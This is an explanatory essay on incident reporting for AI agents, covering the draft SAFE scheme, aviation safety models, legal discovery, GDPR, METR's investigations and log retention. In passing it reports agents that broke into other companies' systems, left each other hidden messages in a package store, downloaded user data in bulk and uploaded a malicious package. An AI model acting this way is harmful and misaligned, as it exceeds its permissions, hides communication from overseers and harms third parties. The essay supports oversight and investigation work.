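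The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. If the new body also collected incident reports, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have to report the same attack to different exchanges. A common format would then matter more than it does now, because the two exchanges would have to match their cases with each other's.

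SAFE is still a draft, and its rules could change. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments. As things stand, SAFE would not bind the two companies whose incidents prompted it.

### How the aviation system earns trust

SAFE's stated model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems. The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to the database. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which the reporter can use as proof of filing. The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations that the person reported within ten days, but not for accidents, crimes or repeat offenders.

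TinyFish credits these arrangements with bringing in more than a million reports without ever compromising a reporter's identity, and points out that SAFE has no equivalent waiver. In August, SAFE also had no independent recipient, because reports would have gone to the alliance. The move to the Linux Foundation partly addresses this. But the foundation gets much of its money from member companies, many of which sell AI or security products, so it is less independent of the industry than NASA is of the FAA.

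Removing identities would be harder for SAFE because only a few companies train the most capable models, while thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft. If a report described agents that left each other messages in a package store, anyone who followed the news would know whose agents they were. The exchange would also need to know who filed the first report in order to handle SAFE's 30-day and 90-day updates, whereas NASA returns the name and keeps no record of it.

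The National Transportation Safety Board, rather than ASRS, investigates aviation crashes. It uses the flight recorders and can demand evidence. American law bars it from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, though the Board can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems, so those cases resemble accidents more than the near misses that pilots report to ASRS. A scheme that followed aviation closely would therefore have separate channels for accidents and near misses, with leniency promised mainly for near misses.

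That second channel might work best for individuals. An engineer who noticed an agent probing the internet could report it without waiting for the company's lawyers, and an exchange could disguise one engineer's report more easily than a company's. The draft invites independent researchers to take part, but it places reporting duties on organisations.

### Evidence that others can demand

TinyFish quotes the SAFE draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". American courts can order a company to hand over relevant records to the other side in a lawsuit, so anyone who sued a member could also obtain the evidence it kept for the exchange. TinyFish expects companies to respond by sharing less.

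The objection is stronger for near misses than for serious incidents. American law already requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI could not safely have deleted its transcripts after 20 July, whether or not it belonged to SAFE. A near miss harms nobody and is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, so a company is usually free to let the records expire. If it keeps them for SAFE and the same fault later injures someone, the injured person's lawyers could use them to show that the company knew about the fault.

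The drafters reply that security companies already share information about threats without special protection. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but his remark is weak evidence about companies outside the coalition. Security companies also mostly share what attackers did to them or their customers, which is less embarrassing to disclose than what their own agents did to others.

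Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for the drafters, because it disclosed its incidents publicly without a safe harbour, even though the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI also disclosed, but Hugging Face had already announced a breach and was investigating it. These cases show that some companies will disclose incidents, but nobody can count the companies that stayed silent.

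A law could protect the report and leave the logs available to the courts, as the American cyber reporting act does. SAFE can't create that protection by contract, because its members can't give up the rights of people who never joined.

### Personal data, court orders and secrets

An agent's records contain information about people who may not know the agent exists. The invoice firm's transcript might include the name and telephone number of someone in the supplier's office. A hiring agent's transcript would include applicants' work histories and perhaps their illnesses. Incident transcripts can expose more people. Anthropic says that in one of its incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company, so the evidence may contain personal data about that company's users.

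The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. They also need a legal basis for holding the data, which a logging duty in the AI Act could provide. SAFE membership is voluntary, so a member would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and show that the interests of the people in the logs don't outweigh its own. A member could justify keeping a month of payment records more easily than a permanent archive of every email the agent read.

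GDPR can also be a reason to keep records. A rejected applicant can ask for a copy of the data the hiring agent used, and a company can refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim. If the employer deleted everything after a week to protect privacy, applicants might be unable to prove discrimination.

A court order can also override a promise to delete records. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and argued that the deleted chats might contain evidence. OpenAI, which normally erased such chats within 30 days, objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20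 million chats with identifying details removed.

The order did not affect business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to retain nothing, since there were no logs to preserve. A company worried about lawsuits could conclude that it should record less. A preservation order can also cover many irrelevant records if nobody can pick out the relevant ones in advance. The publishers wanted chats that reproduced their articles, but OpenAI had to keep the chats of a very large number of people who had never asked about a newspaper.

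These records can also contain company secrets. The chain of thought may reveal how a developer trained its model, and the standing instructions may reveal how a deployer runs its business. Transcripts of attacks can contain working exploits and passwords. Still, developers can sometimes publish more than usual. To let other researchers build on its analysis, Anthropic released the full transcript of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package.

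### What outside investigators agreed to

METR has negotiated access to agent records at both companies, on different terms.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site; the first plan was for two | Eight weeks at first, with extensions by mutual agreement |
| Dates | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
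| Staff | Answered questions and collected data on request | May share confidential information |
| Exclusions | OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the later attack on its infrastructure | None in Anthropic's description |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the broad scope and terms | Anthropic's description does not cover redaction |

The OpenAI investigators saw far more than they could publish. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty such passages, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also had them remove some figures on transcript length and part of one agent's name.

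These limits seem to have had little effect on the findings. The investigators state at the front of the report that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check the missing material, but they at least know that an outsider read it. Any scheme for outside investigation could easily require a statement like this, and the investigator should write it.

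The limit on dates is more troubling. Investigators who can't examine activity from before 26 June can't establish when the behaviour began, and OpenAI's agents had been writing files to the package store since April. The company's response was also out of scope, so the investigators could not ask why staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert. A regulator would want someone independent to answer both questions.

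METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted the free computing credits it needed for its analysis. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging future invitations, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have less need to please the company, but a company with something to lose might then hand over only what the law required. OpenAI twice invited these investigators back, and on the last visit gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

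Anthropic's terms are better as written. Access to earlier and later transcripts lets METR check whether the four incidents were isolated, and staff who are allowed to discuss confidential matters can explain decisions that the transcripts don't record. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Until METR publishes, it is hard to know how much difference the broader terms made.

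### Keeping less, and freezing it in time

Investigators want complete records, but privacy law and the fear of lawsuits give companies reasons to delete them. A company can meet much of both needs by setting different rules for different parts of the record. The periods in the table are examples, and any longer period the law requires would replace them.

| Part of the record | What it holds | How long | Who can read it |
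|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifiers for runs and calls, times, tool names, model version, purpose of the run, outcomes, and hashes of the text | Two years | Security staff; a regulator on request |
| Content | Instructions, messages, tool arguments and results, chain of thought | 30 days for ordinary customer work; a year for security tests and agents with wide powers | A few named staff, with a log of each access |
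| Frozen evidence | Content and metadata from an incident, snapshots of files, and the exact model | Until the case closes | An appointed investigator; affected organisations for actions on their own systems |

The different retention periods for content matter because incidents can go undiscovered for months. OpenAI discovered the attack 90 days after an agent's first confirmed file on the message board, and Anthropic found its oldest incident after seven months. Deleting content after 30 days would have destroyed most of the early evidence in both cases. Those agents were doing security exercises, whose transcripts normally contain little about customers, so the privacy case for quick deletion is weakest for the kind of run that went wrong in 2026.

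Suppose the invoice firm's agent pays the thief on 3 March and the supplier calls on 21 March to ask about its money. Staff search the metadata for payments on 3 March, find the run and freeze its content, which still has 12 days left before deletion. They can now read the forged email and the thief's account number. The bank searches for other payments to that account and finds two more, so the firm freezes those runs too. The firm also asks the developer to keep that version of the model available.

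If the supplier had called in May, the recorded text would no longer have been available. The metadata would still identify the payment call and the model version, and the bank would still have a record of the receiving account. If the email was still in the mailbox, the firm could use its hash to show that the agent had read that exact message. The firm could explain how the theft happened, but it could not examine the agent's reasoning.

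A common schema would help most with the freeze. The firm could ask another company to hold "all calls to this tool, by this model version, between these two dates", and that company could find them without reading anyone's messages. This request is narrower than the order OpenAI received in 2025 because it selects records by field instead of covering every user. It works only if the fields describe the incident, and they would not have described OpenAI's message board.

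Someone also has to decide quickly whether to keep a run's content beyond the 30-day period. A sensible rule might have certain alerts automatically place a two-week hold on the content, during which staff would either confirm the incident or lift the hold. An affected organisation could request the same hold. Without a time limit on holds, cautious lawyers would be tempted to keep everything, and the 30-day period promised in the privacy notice would not be followed in practice.

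Metadata can also reveal private information. A record that an employee's agent called a clinic's booking tool every Tuesday reveals something about that employee, even without any text. The firm should replace the employee's name with a pseudonym and store the list matching names to pseudonyms in a separate place. The records would still be personal data for the firm under GDPR, because it holds that list.

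### How much space the records need

The sizes below are assumptions for a rough calculation, not measurements.

| Record | Assumed size | For 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 1 KB per call | 1 MB |
| Text, with each message stored once | 25 KB per call | 25 MB |
| Text, with the whole conversation stored again at each step | Grows by 25 KB per call to a limit of 1 MB | About 1 GB |
| Screenshots | 500 KB per call | 500 MB |
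| One snapshot of the agent's files | 2 GB | 2 GB |

The third row shows how a careless design can multiply the storage needed. A model usually receives the conversation so far at every step, so software that saves each input in full saves the early messages repeatedly. With these figures, the conversation reaches its limit after 40 calls, and each of the remaining 960 calls adds another megabyte. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash would take about a fortieth of the space.

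Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Two years of metadata would take up 730 GB and cost about $15 a month to store. Thirty days of text would cost about the same if each message were stored once, and a year of text would cost about $180 a month. If the software stored the whole conversation again at every step, a year of text would cost more than $7,000 a month.

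Disk space is therefore a poor reason to delete evidence stored as text. Monitoring services charge much more than the cost of storage because they make the data searchable, and the company also has to pay people to control access and answer requests for erasure. Federal agencies struggled with the 2021 logging order largely because of such costs. Snapshots take up much more space than text. At 1,000 runs a day, one for each run would add 2 TB daily, so it makes sense to store the standard starting environment once and take full snapshots only when something triggers a freeze.

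### Who should hold what

The company that ran the agent should keep the content of the records. A central archive of every company's transcripts would collect passwords, personal data and attack methods, and few companies would agree to contribute. But a company with sole control could delete embarrassing parts of the log, so it should regularly send hashes of the log to an outside party, such as an auditor or whoever receives its incident reports, to make later changes detectable.

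Others need much less than the full record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing a repeat, discovering new risks, testing whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance. An insurer can estimate risks from incident counts and losses. Other companies need to know the method and the control that failed. An exchange can describe both without saying whose agent was involved, at least when many companies use similar agents.

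The affected organisation has a stronger claim than either. SAFE would have members notify the organisation, but a notice that an agent broke in is of limited use to a company that detected nothing. The company needs a record of the commands the agent ran on its machines, the data the agent copied and the credentials it used. The developer can extract these from a transcript without handing over the rest of the model's reasoning.

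An investigator whom the company didn't choose alone should have full access to the records. A regulator could appoint the investigator after a serious incident, or SAFE could keep a panel of investigators and let members reject one with a conflict of interest. Whoever appoints the investigator should also set the investigation's dates and make sure it covers the company's own response. The company could still ask to remove secrets from the public version, but the investigator would state whether anything important was missing.

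Most incidents won't justify an analysis like the one at OpenAI, which took roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The invoice firm lost €1,840. For a loss of that size, the firm can send the exchange a few lines of metadata and a short account of the forged email, and an analyst there can check whether other firms have paid the same thief.
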